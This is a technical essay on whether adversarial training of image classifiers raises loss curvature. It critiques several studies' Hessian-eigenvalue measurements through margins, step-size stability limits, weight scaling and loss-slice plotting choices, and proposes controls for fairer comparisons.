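The choice of normalisation can reverse the result. Dividing the weight by the loss at the same margin turns the increase into a decrease, while dividing by the loss at random parameters, which would be close to ln 2 for every budget here, preserves the near doubling. The raw eigenvalue is still the right quantity for calculating a stable step size. But one must compare networks at the same training loss to learn whether attacks make the landscape rougher, beyond making the images harder to fit.

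Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues extends the upper half of this table to a whole dataset. They fix the norm of the weights at 1, so an attack with budget ε removes exactly ε from every margin. By the theorem, curvature then rises with ε in every direction, as long as the data remain linearly separable under attack.

The proof assumes that the weights at which one measures the curvature classify every attacked image correctly. Separability guarantees only that some such weights exist. For an image that the attack already pushes to the wrong side, a stronger attack lowers the curvature weight, as in the last two rows of the table. Liu and colleagues add that the conclusion holds in practice if the model classifies the overwhelming majority of attacked images correctly. The ResNet18 that Yamada and colleagues trained at 8/255 got only 64% right, so it did not meet this condition.

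The theorem also compares different budgets at the same weights, whereas the experiments compare networks that trained separately, and training can cancel the difference in curvature. In the one-parameter model with x = 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 shrinks the input to 0.5. Training on the clean loss from a weight of zero, with small steps, until the number of steps times the step size reaches 100 gives a margin of 4.57 and a curvature of 0.0102. Attacking this model halves its margin and raises the curvature to 0.0210. But if the model trains against the attack from the start, for the same length of time, the curvature ends at 0.0100.

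After a long training time t, the curvature in this model is about 1/t for any attack budget ε below 1. The attack leaves p larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)², but the curvature also includes a factor of (1 − ε)², the square of the attacked input, so the two cancel. Deep networks may behave differently, but the example shows that higher curvature at fixed weights does not imply higher curvature after training.

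### A theorem about separately trained models

Yamada and colleagues compare the best weights for each attack size ε. For logistic regression with an ℓ2 attack, they derive a Hessian whose eigenvalue is ε/(2‖w‖₂) in every direction perpendicular to the weight vector w and zero along w. If these weights have similar norms, the top eigenvalue is roughly proportional to ε.

The proof assumes that the gradient is zero for each image separately, which is much stronger than a zero average. In logistic regression, the gradient for one image has length p‖x*‖₂. It is zero only if p is zero, which is impossible with finite weights, or if the attacked image is entirely black. The formula relies on the second case, so every training image must have a length exactly equal to the budget, and all of them must lie on one line through the origin. The model then assigns 50% to each class, which gives the factor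 of ½.

Real images do not satisfy this condition. A digit with 100 white pixels on a black background has an ℓ2 norm of 10, while the experiments used ℓ2 budgets of up to 1.

Yamada and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, when training with random noise, the eigenvalues go to zero as the loss does. They conclude that adversarial perturbations sharpen the landscape much more than random ones. But for random noise they make the gradient vanish by letting p go to zero. Letting p go to zero in the adversarial loss also removes all its curvature, because both terms of its Hessian contain p. The contrast between the two theorems therefore comes from their different assumptions.

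Their measurements are more useful. They trained logistic regression to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and found that the top three eigenvalues grew almost linearly with ε, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, while the norm of the weights changed little. These results fit their formula, but they also fit the margin explanation, since a smooth effect often looks linear over a small range of ε.

Margins can also explain why random noise had much less effect in their experiments. Suppose a model has 784 weights of equal size, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, or 28ε‖w‖₂. Uniform random noise with the same budget shifts the margin by about 0.58ε‖w‖₂, because most of the pixel changes cancel. The attack therefore changes the margin about 48 times as much, and it always lowers it. Accuracy on the training images followed the same pattern. At an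 ℓ2 budget of 1, it fell from 99.89% to 99.49% with adversarial training but only to 99.88% with random noise.

### Do attacks change more where the curvature is high?

Liu and colleagues compared attacks on either side of a trained network in weight space to test whether changes in the attack cause the high curvature. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the attacks differed far more along the Hessian's top eigenvector than along random directions. Liu and colleagues saw this as support for their claim that abrupt changes in the attack make the loss non-smooth.

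They measured the difference between the two perturbations of each image by their cosine similarity. If two ℓ∞ attacks both move every pixel by the full budget, a similarity of 1 means the perturbations are identical, and a similarity of 0.6 means a fifth of the pixels moved in opposite directions. Four repetitions of each measurement gave almost the same results.

But moving along the top eigenvector also changes the network more than moving in a random direction. The average curvature along a random direction equals the average of all the eigenvalues. If 20 eigenvalues of a network with 11 million parameters were 100 and the rest were zero, that average would be about 0.0002. A short move in a random direction therefore barely changes the loss. Liu and colleagues found that such moves did not change the robust error, while moves along the top eigenvector raised it sharply. On MNIST, they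 plotted similarities only where robust training accuracy stayed above 70%, because below that they did not consider the parameters close to the original ones.

PGD computes its perturbation from the network's gradients, so a larger change in the network will usually produce a larger change in the attack, even if the adversarial loss is perfectly smooth. A fairer test would lengthen the steps in the random directions until the robust error rose as much as it did along the eigenvector, and then compare the attacks.

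The experiment also does not establish the direction of causation. If Liu and colleagues computed the eigenvector with the attacked images held fixed, they selected a direction in which the loss curves strongly even when the attack does not change. Running the finite-difference check along this direction, with both new and fixed attacks, would show how much the changing attack adds to the curvature.

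### Why did Yao and colleagues find smaller eigenvalues?

Two years earlier, Yao and colleagues had reported that adversarial training leads to flatter regions. They trained networks on clean images for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, then on attacked images for a few more. The top 20 Hessian eigenvalues were noticeably smaller afterwards. They tried five attacks, including FGSM, a ten-step version of it, and two methods that use second derivatives with respect to the image.

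| | Liu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on MNIST | 100 epochs from scratch | 5 epochs after clean training |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 200 epochs from scratch | 10 epochs after clean training |
| ℓ∞ budgets on MNIST | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 to 8/255 | 0.02, about 5/255 |
| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet18 | Six-layer network before the output, without batch normalisation |
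| Loss used for the Hessian | Adversarial loss | Probably clean loss |

Budget size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Both groups used a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.02 is within the range that Liu and colleagues tested.

The choice of loss is a more plausible explanation. Yao and colleagues say they computed the Hessian on the training dataset or random subsets of it, and they say in the caption to their MNIST results that the images for the single-image Hessians came from the clean training data. This strongly suggests that they differentiated the clean loss both before and after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues instead compared the clean loss of a clean-trained network with the adversarial loss of an adversarially trained one, so both the network and the loss changed.

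Curvature can appear to rise under one of these designs and fall under the other, even for the same two models. Suppose a model has a margin of 3 on an image after clean training, which gives a curvature weight of 0.045. Adversarial training raises the clean margin to 4, and the attack lowers it to 2. On the clean image, the weight falls to 0.018, in line with the result of Yao and colleagues. On the attacked image, it is 0.105, so a comparison like that of Liu and colleagues shows an increase. Measuring the curvature of both losses on both networks would separate the effect of training from that of the attack.

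Yao and colleagues also changed the learning rate when they switched to attacked images. During clean training they started at 0.01 and halved the rate every five epochs, so it was about 0.00000002 for the last five of the 100 epochs. They then restarted at 0.01, about 500,000 times higher. Larger steps can push a network out of highly curved regions without any attack. A few extra epochs on clean images at the restarted learning rate would have shown how much of the flattening came from the restart.

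This cannot be the whole explanation if the other results from Yao and colleagues hold. They also tracked the top eigenvalue throughout training for several batch sizes and found that robust training kept it lower in those runs too. Those results are still consistent with the view that adversarial training can flatten the clean loss while the adversarial loss remains sharper.

### Sparse attacks and other norms

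Zhong and colleagues computed the top ten Hessian eigenvalues of the adversarial loss for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under attacks with different norms. The eigenvalues grew with the ℓ0 budget. They were also larger for ℓ0 attacks than for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with their usual budgets, even when the ℓ0 attacker could change only one pixel.

Zhong and colleagues used a different training method for each of the four networks, so the networks differed in more than the norm. They trained the ℓ0 network with a one-step sparse attack and the ℓ2 network with a one-step version of PGD. For the ℓ1 network they used Fast-EG-ℓ1, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. For the ℓ∞ network they used GradAlign, which prevents it by keeping the gradients on clean and attacked images aligned. Only the ℓ0 network suffered catastrophic overfitting.

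In the same paper, the one-step ℓ0 method fails badly. After training with a budget of 20 pixels, the network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images under the one-step attack, but none under a stronger ensemble of sparse attacks. With training budgets of 40 and 120 pixels, clean accuracy fell to 70.2% and 32.5%, and robust accuracy remained zero. The growth of the eigenvalues with the ℓ0 budget may therefore reflect increasingly severe training failure.

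Zhong and colleagues conclude that a rough landscape makes catastrophic overfitting worse. These measurements are equally consistent with the reverse, that overfitting to a weak attack leads the network into a rough region. As further evidence for their conclusion, Zhong and colleagues trained with a 20-step sparse attack, with and without a rule that stops the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Without the rule, the gradients grew large and catastrophic overfitting still occurred. But stopping early also weakens the attack, which could by itself make the gradients smaller and training more stable.

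A better comparison would use the same training method for every norm and include only networks that stay robust. Some ℓ0 networks do stay robust: one trained with an improved one-step method by Zhong and colleagues reached 63.0% accuracy under the strong ensemble of attacks.

### Curvature over the course of training

The answer also depends on the epoch at which curvature is measured. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once on clean images and once with PGD attacks at 8/255. In both runs they lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. They measured curvature at every epoch and, like Liu and colleagues, used the clean loss for the clean run and the adversarial loss for the adversarial run.

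In the adversarial run, the top eigenvalues stayed small until epoch 100, grew about fourfold by epoch 150, and kept rising after the next cut in the learning rate. In the clean run, the top eigenvalues also grew at a learning rate of 0.01, but suddenly dropped to almost zero at 0.001. Liu and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for ResNet18. If their runs behaved similarly, they compared the networks when the gap between the adversarial and clean eigenvalues was especially wide.

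Xu and Zhang attribute the growth partly to the learning rate. At their momentum of 0.9, the stability limit on the top eigenvalue rises from 38 to 380 and then to 3,800 over the three stages. But the limit was the same for both runs, so it cannot explain why their final curvatures differed so much.

The margin explanation predicts the collapse in the clean run, because the curvature weight approaches zero as a network becomes confident and correct on every training image. The growth in the adversarial run is harder to explain this way, because the robust training loss kept falling after epoch 100 while the eigenvalues rose. In the two-class case, the curvature weight also can't exceed 0.25, so it is unlikely to increase fourfold if the network is already uncertain about many images. Some of the growth probably came from the network's scores becoming more sensitive to its parameters.

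Xu and Zhang also present a proposition that reducing the adversarial loss far enough requires large top eigenvalues. This cannot be true of every model, because in the one-parameter model with a budget below 1, long training drives both the adversarial loss and the curvature to zero. The proposition must therefore depend on further assumptions about the network or the data.

The most recent measurements suggest the opposite. Feng and Paudice observed that the top eigenvalue declines late in adversarial training, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that it plateaus near 2/η in clean training. The decline occurred in four types of network on CIFAR-10 (a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

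They also checked whether the decline occurs simply because the training images change at every step. They replaced the attacks on the convolutional network with new small random perturbations at each step. The eigenvalue then behaved much as it does in clean training, so the decline depends on the perturbations being adversarial.

Feng and Paudice used squared error instead of cross-entropy, which may be an especially important difference from the earlier studies. The second derivative of squared error with respect to the network's output is constant, so an attack cannot raise the curvature by making the network less certain. If the margin effect causes much of the increase under cross-entropy, the increase should be weaker or absent here. However, these experiments also used full batches and a constant step size, so they do not isolate the effect of the loss. Training the same network in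 the same way with each loss would do so.

Feng and Paudice also analyse a model with two parameters, x and y, in which the attacker can shift x by up to c. Near its minimum, the adversarial loss is ½(|x| + c)²y². Without an attack, every point where x or y is zero is a minimum, and gradient descent from their chosen starting points ends with a curvature close to 2/η, where η is the step size. With an attack, only the points where y is zero are minima, and the curvature there is (|x| + c)². Gradient descent also brings x close to zero, so the final curvature is at most of order η + c². With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, for example, the curvature at x = 0 is 0.01, compared with about 200 for clean training.

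In this model, introducing a small attack greatly lowers the final curvature, but the curvature at any given minimum rises as the attack gets stronger. Comparing clean training with one attack budget can therefore lead to a different conclusion from comparing several non-zero budgets. The model also becomes flat by ignoring its input, because its output is zero whenever y is zero. Zero is the correct output in this example, but a network that classifies images cannot reach a low loss by ignoring its input.

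## When does a large top eigenvalue mean that training is hard?

Liu and colleagues take the growth of the top Hessian eigenvalues as evidence that larger budgets make the loss harder to optimise. This follows if high curvature forces training to take smaller steps, and experiments on clean data show that it can. But a top eigenvalue also depends on the scale of the weights, the step size and how well the network fits its data, so it can be large in a network that trained without difficulty.

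### Curvature and divergence in ordinary training

Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, measured the top eigenvalue λ while training many kinds of network on clean data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and transformers for language modelling and translation. They varied the step size η, the initial weights and the use of normalisation layers, and compared runs with and without warm-up, an initial period in which the step size climbs from zero to its peak.

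On every dataset, training succeeded only if it reached a region where λ was at most about 2/η. Networks that diverged had larger eigenvalues shortly beforehand. Three runs of a WideResNet without batch normalisation, all with a peak step size of 0.1, show the effect:

- With the default initial weights and no warm-up, the network diverged within three steps.
- With the same weights and 1,000 steps of warm-up, the curvature fell as the step size rose, and training succeeded.
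- With MetaInit, a method for choosing initial weights at which the loss has little curvature, training succeeded without warm-up. The curvature then rose until it fluctuated around 2/η.

High curvature also slowed networks that did not diverge. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, which normally allows training to take fewer, larger steps. When Gilmer and colleagues increased the batch size for a WideResNet with batch normalisation, the number of steps it needed to reach 85% accuracy fell almost in proportion. A version without batch normalisation, whose initial weights they had multiplied by 1.5 to raise its curvature, gained very little. Its best step size stayed at about 0.003 for every batch size and was almost always the largest at which training did not diverge. They suggest comparing the best step size with the largest stable one as a diagnostic. If the two are close, curvature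 is probably limiting the speed of training.

This is good evidence of a causal link, because Gilmer and colleagues deliberately changed the curvature and training changed with it. But the evidence concerns curvature relative to the step size, mostly early in a run, and Liu and colleagues measured finished networks, which were past that stage. Even curvature measured at the very start can be a poor guide to whether training will succeed. Some of Gilmer and colleagues' networks began with λ below 2/η and still diverged, because the curvature rose sharply in the first steps, while others began above 2/η and trained well after a brief unstable period.

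### The scale of the weights

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without affecting its robustness. Scaling the network up by a factor of 2 lowered its top eigenvalue from 1990 to 505, and scaling it down by 2 raised the eigenvalue to 7936.

These numbers follow an inverse-square law. Suppose that multiplying the weights θ by a constant c never changes the loss, so that L(cθ) = L(θ). Batch normalisation makes this nearly true of the weights that feed into it, because it divides out their scale. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ once, and then again, gives

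c ∇L(cθ) = ∇L(θ) and c² H(cθ) = H(θ),

where H is the Hessian. Doubling the weights therefore divides every eigenvalue by four, and halving them multiplies every eigenvalue by four. Starting from 1990, the law predicts 497.5 and 7960, and both measurements are within 2% of these values. The geometric reason is that only the direction of the weight vector matters. A sideways move of a given length turns a vector twice as long through half the angle.

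Rescaling of this kind doesn't make gradient descent any harder, as long as the step size changes too. At 2θ the gradient is half as large as at θ, so a step of size 4η leads to

2θ − 4η · ½∇L(θ) = 2(θ − η∇L(θ)),

which is exactly twice the result of the original step. Every later step matches in the same way. Without weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, the two runs pass through the same sequence of predictions, although their eigenvalues differ by a factor of four throughout. A comparison across attack budgets has to allow for this. If training against a larger budget left the weights 30% smaller, that alone would double the top eigenvalue.

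Stutz and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cite a related argument by Dinh and colleagues, which applies to ReLU networks without batch normalisation. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. Multiplying the weights and biases of one layer by a and dividing the weights of the next layer by a therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged. An example is a network with two weights, w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), one training input x = 1 and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 gives the same predictions and zero loss. The top eigenvalue at such a point is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) but 100.01 at (10, 0.1), and it grows without limit as the two weights become more unequal.

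In this second case, the larger eigenvalue does affect training. Near (10, 0.1), gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below about 0.02, compared with 1 near (1, 1). No single change in step size recovers the original run, because one weight grew while the other shrank. The top eigenvalue can therefore be the right guide to a stable step size at a particular setting of the weights, even though it is not a property of the function the network computes.

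### How the step size controls the curvature

In full-batch clean training, the top eigenvalue rises and then plateaus near 2/η. Cohen and colleagues call the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. They say they do not know why the rise occurs. The eigenvalue stops rising because training becomes unstable in the most curved direction, and this instability moves the parameters to a flatter region.

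The two-parameter model of Feng and Paudice shows how this can happen. Near its minimum and without an attack, its loss is ½x²y². When x is close to zero, the curvature in the x direction is y². With a step size of 0.1, the stability limit is 20. If training starts at x = 0.01 and y = 4.6, the curvature is 21.2, so at first x changes sign at every step and grows in size by about 12%. The gradient with respect to y is x²y, so each step also lowers y a little. When x is swinging between about −0.18 and 0.18, y² has dropped to 20. The swings then die away, and the curvature settles at about 19. During the run, the loss rises from 0.001 to about 0.3 before falling to zero. In a real network, progressive sharpening then pushes the curvature up again.

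The same network can therefore have very different curvature at different step sizes. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, its top eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the eigenvalue below 2/η throughout that training would require a step size under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a step size of 0.16, where 2/η is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. This run had far lower curvature, but it was about 50 times faster because its steps were larger. The eigenvalue of 2,227.6 doesn't show that this network and dataset are hard to optimise.

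Cutting the step size part-way through a run has a similar effect. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained with a limit of 200 until the eigenvalue settled there, then reduced the step size so that the limit became 300. The eigenvalue started rising at once and stopped at the new limit.

Most studies of adversarial training use momentum, which changes the limit. Heavy-ball momentum, also called Polyak momentum, adds β times the previous step to each new one. On a quadratic loss, the distance u from the minimum along an eigenvector then follows

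uₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ) uₜ − β uₜ₋₁.

At the edge of stability, u alternates between 1 and −1. Substituting uₜ₊₁ = 1, uₜ = −1 and uₜ₋₁ = 1 gives ηλ = 2 + 2β. For β = 0.9, the limit on λ is therefore 3.8/η, which is 38 at a step size of 0.1 and 3,800 at 0.001. With Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient slightly further ahead, the limit is about 1.36/η, so the choice between two common kinds of momentum changes it by a factor of 2.8.

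Under the step-size schedule that Liu and colleagues used for ResNet18, training can therefore remain stable with 100 times as much curvature at the end as in the first stage. An eigenvalue like the 1990 that Stutz and colleagues measured would be far above the limit at a step size of 0.1 but well within it at 0.001. Eigenvalues measured after the step size has fallen are therefore weak evidence about the curvature earlier in training.

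These limits are exact only for full batches and quadratic losses. With small batches, the top eigenvalue often stays lower. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (2024), the product ηλ for a ResNet18 on CIFAR stayed well below the full-batch limit of 2 at all but the largest step size. The figures of 38 and 3,800 are therefore rough upper limits that a particular run may never reach.

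### Does the same rule hold in adversarial training?

Two studies track the top eigenvalue closely enough to test this. Xu and Zhang attribute the low curvature before their first cut in the step size to the stability limit, which is plausible for that stage. But the limit cannot explain the eigenvalue at the second cut. If it was at most 38 at epoch 100, the fourfold growth they report would bring it to at most 152 at epoch 150, less than half of the new limit of 380. The curvature was still rising when they cut the step size again. So the top eigenvalue of a trained network can depend on how many epochs it spent at each step size, as well as on the step size itself.

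Feng and Paudice kept the step size constant, so such cuts cannot explain the late decline they observed. They trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 to 4/255. The decline appeared with one-step and PGD attacks, with 600 and 800 training images, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The edge-of-stability rule therefore does not directly apply to adversarial training, at least for small datasets and the squared-error loss they used.

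Once the eigenvalue started to fall in their runs, the adversarial loss went up and down from step to step, although it still fell over longer periods. This is puzzling because on a smooth loss with curvature well below 2/η, each step should lower the loss. The attack changes during training, which may add curvature or kinks that their eigenvalue doesn't include, since they computed it with the attack held fixed. They may also have missed brief peaks in the eigenvalue, because they updated the top eigenvector only once every 100 steps and measured the curvature along the old direction in between. That method can underestimate the top eigenvalue but can't overestimate it.

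Their theory of logistic regression includes a case where training fails even though the fixed-attack eigenvalue looks harmless. For an ℓ∞ budget of 1 and 1,000 training steps, their construction has a single training input with one strong feature, of size 2, and 16 trillion faint features, each of size one four-millionth. A robust classifier exists because the attack cannot cancel the strong feature. But each step of gradient descent pushes the weights on the faint features across zero, and the attack then flips the sign of its perturbation to each of those features.

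Their proof implies that, for any step size of 0.0001 or more, the loss rises from 0.69 to above 24 after 1,000 steps. By then the model confidently predicts the wrong label, so the curvature weight p(1 − p) is almost zero. The product ηλ is at most about 0.05, far below the limit of 2. No real dataset looks like this, but the example shows that a small fixed-attack eigenvalue does not guarantee easy training.

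### Separating poor fit from sensitivity

With cross-entropy, curvature also rises when a network is uncertain about its answers, as the logistic example showed. In a deep network, one can isolate this effect by splitting the Hessian in two. Let z be the scores that the network gives the classes for one attacked image, p the corresponding probabilities, and J the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters. With the attack held fixed, the Hessian for that image is

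JᵀSJ + Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) ∇²zₖ, where S = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first part, JᵀSJ, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It combines the curvature of cross-entropy in the scores, S, with the sensitivity of the scores to the parameters, J. The second part contains the network's own curvature, weighted by the errors in its probabilities.

| Probabilities among ten classes | Top eigenvalue of S | Size of the error vector p − t |
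|---|---|---|
| Correct class 99%, one rival 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Correct class 50%, one rival 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| All ten classes 10% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Correct class 1%, one rival 99% | 0.02 | 1.40 |

If an attack moves a network from the first row to the second, the top eigenvalue of S grows 25-fold, even if J stays the same. The loss has as little curvature with respect to the scores for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer, but the mistake gives much more weight to the second part of the Hessian.

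In clean training, Cohen and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix was very close to that of the full Hessian. They also computed the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ averaged over the training images, which measures only how sensitive the network's scores are to its weights. Late in training with cross-entropy, this eigenvalue kept rising while the top Hessian eigenvalue fell, so the loss became flatter because the network grew more confident. A network that trains against strong attacks may never become that confident, in which case it keeps curvature that a cleanly trained network loses.

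Measuring JᵀJ for each attack budget would show whether attacks also make the scores more sensitive, but Liu and colleagues report only eigenvalues of the whole Hessian, as do Xu and Zhang. The second part of the Hessian also needs checking. It may matter more in adversarial training than in clean training, because misclassified images have large errors, and the ResNet18 that Yamada and colleagues trained at 8/255 misclassified 36% of its attacked training images.

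With squared error, S is constant, so the late decline that Feng and Paudice observed must come from the scores becoming less sensitive or from the second part of the Hessian.

High curvature from a poor fit limits the step size, but progress can still be slow when the fit is good and the curvature is low. In a one-parameter logistic model with input 1 and a margin of 5, the gradient and the second derivative are both about 0.0067. A gradient step with step size 1 raises the margin by only about 0.0067, although the loss is almost flat.

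### Why the rest of the spectrum matters

Even on a quadratic loss, the top eigenvalue alone does not determine how long training takes. It limits the step size, but training time also depends on how quickly gradient descent converges along the flatter directions at that step size. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The table below uses a step size of one over the top eigenvalue and counts the steps needed to reduce the distance from the minimum tenfold along the flattest direction.

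| Eigenvalues | Condition number | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 2,000 and 100 | 20 | 45 |
| 20 and 0.01 | 2,000 | about 4,600 |

Multiplying both eigenvalues by 100 doesn't change the speed of training, but keeping the top one at 20 and making the other 100 times smaller makes training about 100 times slower. With well-tuned momentum, training time still grows with the condition number, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues, but only as roughly its square root.

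The literal condition number is useless for a deep network because many directions have almost no curvature. Some of these directions have no effect on the loss, so slow progress along them doesn't matter, but much of the remaining improvement may lie along others. A more useful measurement would give the distribution of the eigenvalues and the share of the gradient in each part of it. The Lanczos method can estimate both, but papers on adversarial training usually report only the few largest eigenvalues. Work on clean training has the same gap. Gilmer and colleagues say that they did not study the ratio of smaller eigenvalues to the largest, and that better initial weights might have lasting effects on this ratio that their analysis missed.

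### A fair comparison across attack budgets

The most direct test of whether curvature makes adversarial training harder is to train at many constant step sizes for each perturbation budget. One would record the largest step size that does not diverge, the one that trains fastest, and the number of steps the fastest one takes to reach a given adversarial loss, chosen so that the network can reach it at every budget. If larger budgets lower the largest stable step size, and the fastest step size is always close to that limit, then curvature is slowing training. If the fastest step size is well below the limit, gradient noise or something else is more likely the cause.

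Comparing the eigenvalues themselves requires several controls:

- **Optimiser:** Use the same step size, momentum and batch size for every budget, and report ηλ throughout the run. If the step size changes during training, compare networks before the first cut as well as at the end.
- **Fit:** Compare networks at the same adversarial training loss, and report the eigenvalues of JᵀJ alongside those of the Hessian. Equal losses can still hide different mixtures of confident and uncertain predictions.
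- **Weight scale:** Measure curvature for a given *relative* change in each layer's weights, by multiplying each row and column of the Hessian by the norm of the layer it belongs to. In the two-weight ReLU example, this gives a top eigenvalue of 2 at every minimum, including (10, 0.1).
- **Attack:** Use the same number of attack steps and random starts for every budget, with attack step sizes in proportion to the budget. Check a few directions with finite differences and fresh attacks, since the fixed-attack Hessian can miss curvature.
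- **Chance:** Train several networks from different random starting weights at each budget, so that differences between runs do not pass for an effect of the attack.

The relative measure in the third item is for comparing networks. Calculating a stable step size for plain gradient descent still requires the ordinary eigenvalue, because gradient descent applies the same step size to every layer, regardless of the scale of that layer's weights.

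## What can plots of the loss around a trained model show?

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to one setting of the parameters. A loss slice, which plots the loss along one or two directions through a trained network, can cover a much wider region. Papers on adversarial training often present slices as evidence that the landscape is rough or sharp. But the same network can look flat or steep depending on how the researchers choose the directions, scale them and attack the images.

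### Directions and their lengths

A one-dimensional slice plots the loss L(θ* + ad) against the number a, where θ* is the trained parameters and d is a direction with one entry per parameter. A two-dimensional slice adds a second direction e and plots L(θ* + ad + be) as a surface or contour map. Two-dimensional slices of an adversarial loss take a long time to compute if every plotted point needs a new attack. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that, for one ResNet-18 on a single graphics card, a one-dimensional slice takes about two hours and a two-dimensional slice about four days.

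The length of d matters as much as its direction. The two-weight ReLU network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss from 0 to 0.02 at the first point and to 0.52 at the second, so the second minimum would look far sharper on a plot.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, proposed filter normalisation to correct for this. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one unit of a fully connected layer. The method draws every entry of d from a normal distribution, then gives each filter's part of d the same length as the filter itself:

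d_j ← d_j · ‖θ_j‖ / ‖d_j‖,

where j labels the filter. At a = 0.1, every filter has moved by 10% of its own length. In the two-weight example each weight is its own filter, so if both grow by 10%, their product becomes 1.21 and the loss becomes 0.02 at both points.

Li and colleagues showed that unnormalised plots can mislead. They trained a VGG network on clean CIFAR-10 images with batches of 128 and of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. The small-batch network lay in the wider valley when they trained without weight decay, but the large-batch network did when they added it, even though the small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases. Training with small batches takes more updates, so weight decay had shrunk that network's weights more, and a step of a given length has a larger effect on a network with small weights.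 After filter normalisation, the differences in width were much smaller.

Filter normalisation limits changes in the weights but not in the outputs. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that some networks therefore still suffer a "value explosion", in which layer outputs change uncontrollably. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the filter it perturbs, so at a = 1 each filter becomes about √2 times as long. If the outputs of each layer grow in proportion and nothing rescales them, 20 layers multiply the final scores by about 1,000. A steep rise in loss at the edge of a slice may come from this growth, at parameters far from any that the optimiser would visit.

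### Keep the attacked images or attack again?

To plot an adversarial loss, one can either attack the trained network once and reuse those images at every point, or attack each perturbed network afresh. If the attacks are exact, the curve from the fixed images equals the adversarial loss at the centre and is never above it elsewhere. The one-parameter model with x = 1 and a budget of 0.6 shows how much the fixed images can hide. Suppose the slice is centred on θ = −0.5, where the worst input is 0.4.

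| θ | Loss with the input fixed at 0.4 | Loss with a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 (centre) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.78 |

The worst input switches to 1.6 at θ = 0. Keeping the input fixed removes the kink this switch causes and gives a loss at θ = 1 that is only about half the true value. A slice computed with fixed images therefore cannot provide evidence about kinks that come from the attack.

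*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attacks the images again at every point in the plot. It criticises two earlier papers for plotting with images attacked in advance, which it says "severely underestimate" the adversarial loss. The general point is right, but it isn't clear that either paper did this.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the loss around two ResNets with about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, the ordinary network got every image wrong and the adversarially trained one got 44.7% right. The two surfaces looked much the same, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss over parameters has no clear relation to robustness. But they don't mention attacked images when describing these surfaces, so they probably plotted the loss on clean images. If so, their result doesn't bear on the shape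 of the adversarial loss.

Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, trained a ResNet-32 on clean images, attacked each training image once, and then fine-tuned the network for 200 epochs on the clean and attacked images together. They did this separately for FGSM, PGD and an attack that shifts pixels sideways. The loss surface looked smoothest around the original network and sharpest around the one fine-tuned with FGSM.

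Prabhu and colleagues do not say whether they plotted the loss on clean images, attacked images or both. Even if they used attacked images, those images came from attacks on the original network and would not be the worst case for the fine-tuned network. The plot could therefore understate the adversarial loss even at its centre.

The choice between fixed and new attacks probably matters less near the centre of a random slice than along the top eigenvector, where Liu and colleagues found that the attacks changed much more.

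### What a random direction averages away

Random directions also give a particular view of curvature. Let v be a random direction of length 1, and let the Hessian H have eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ with unit eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ. The curvature along v is

vᵀHv = Σᵢ λᵢ (v · uᵢ)².

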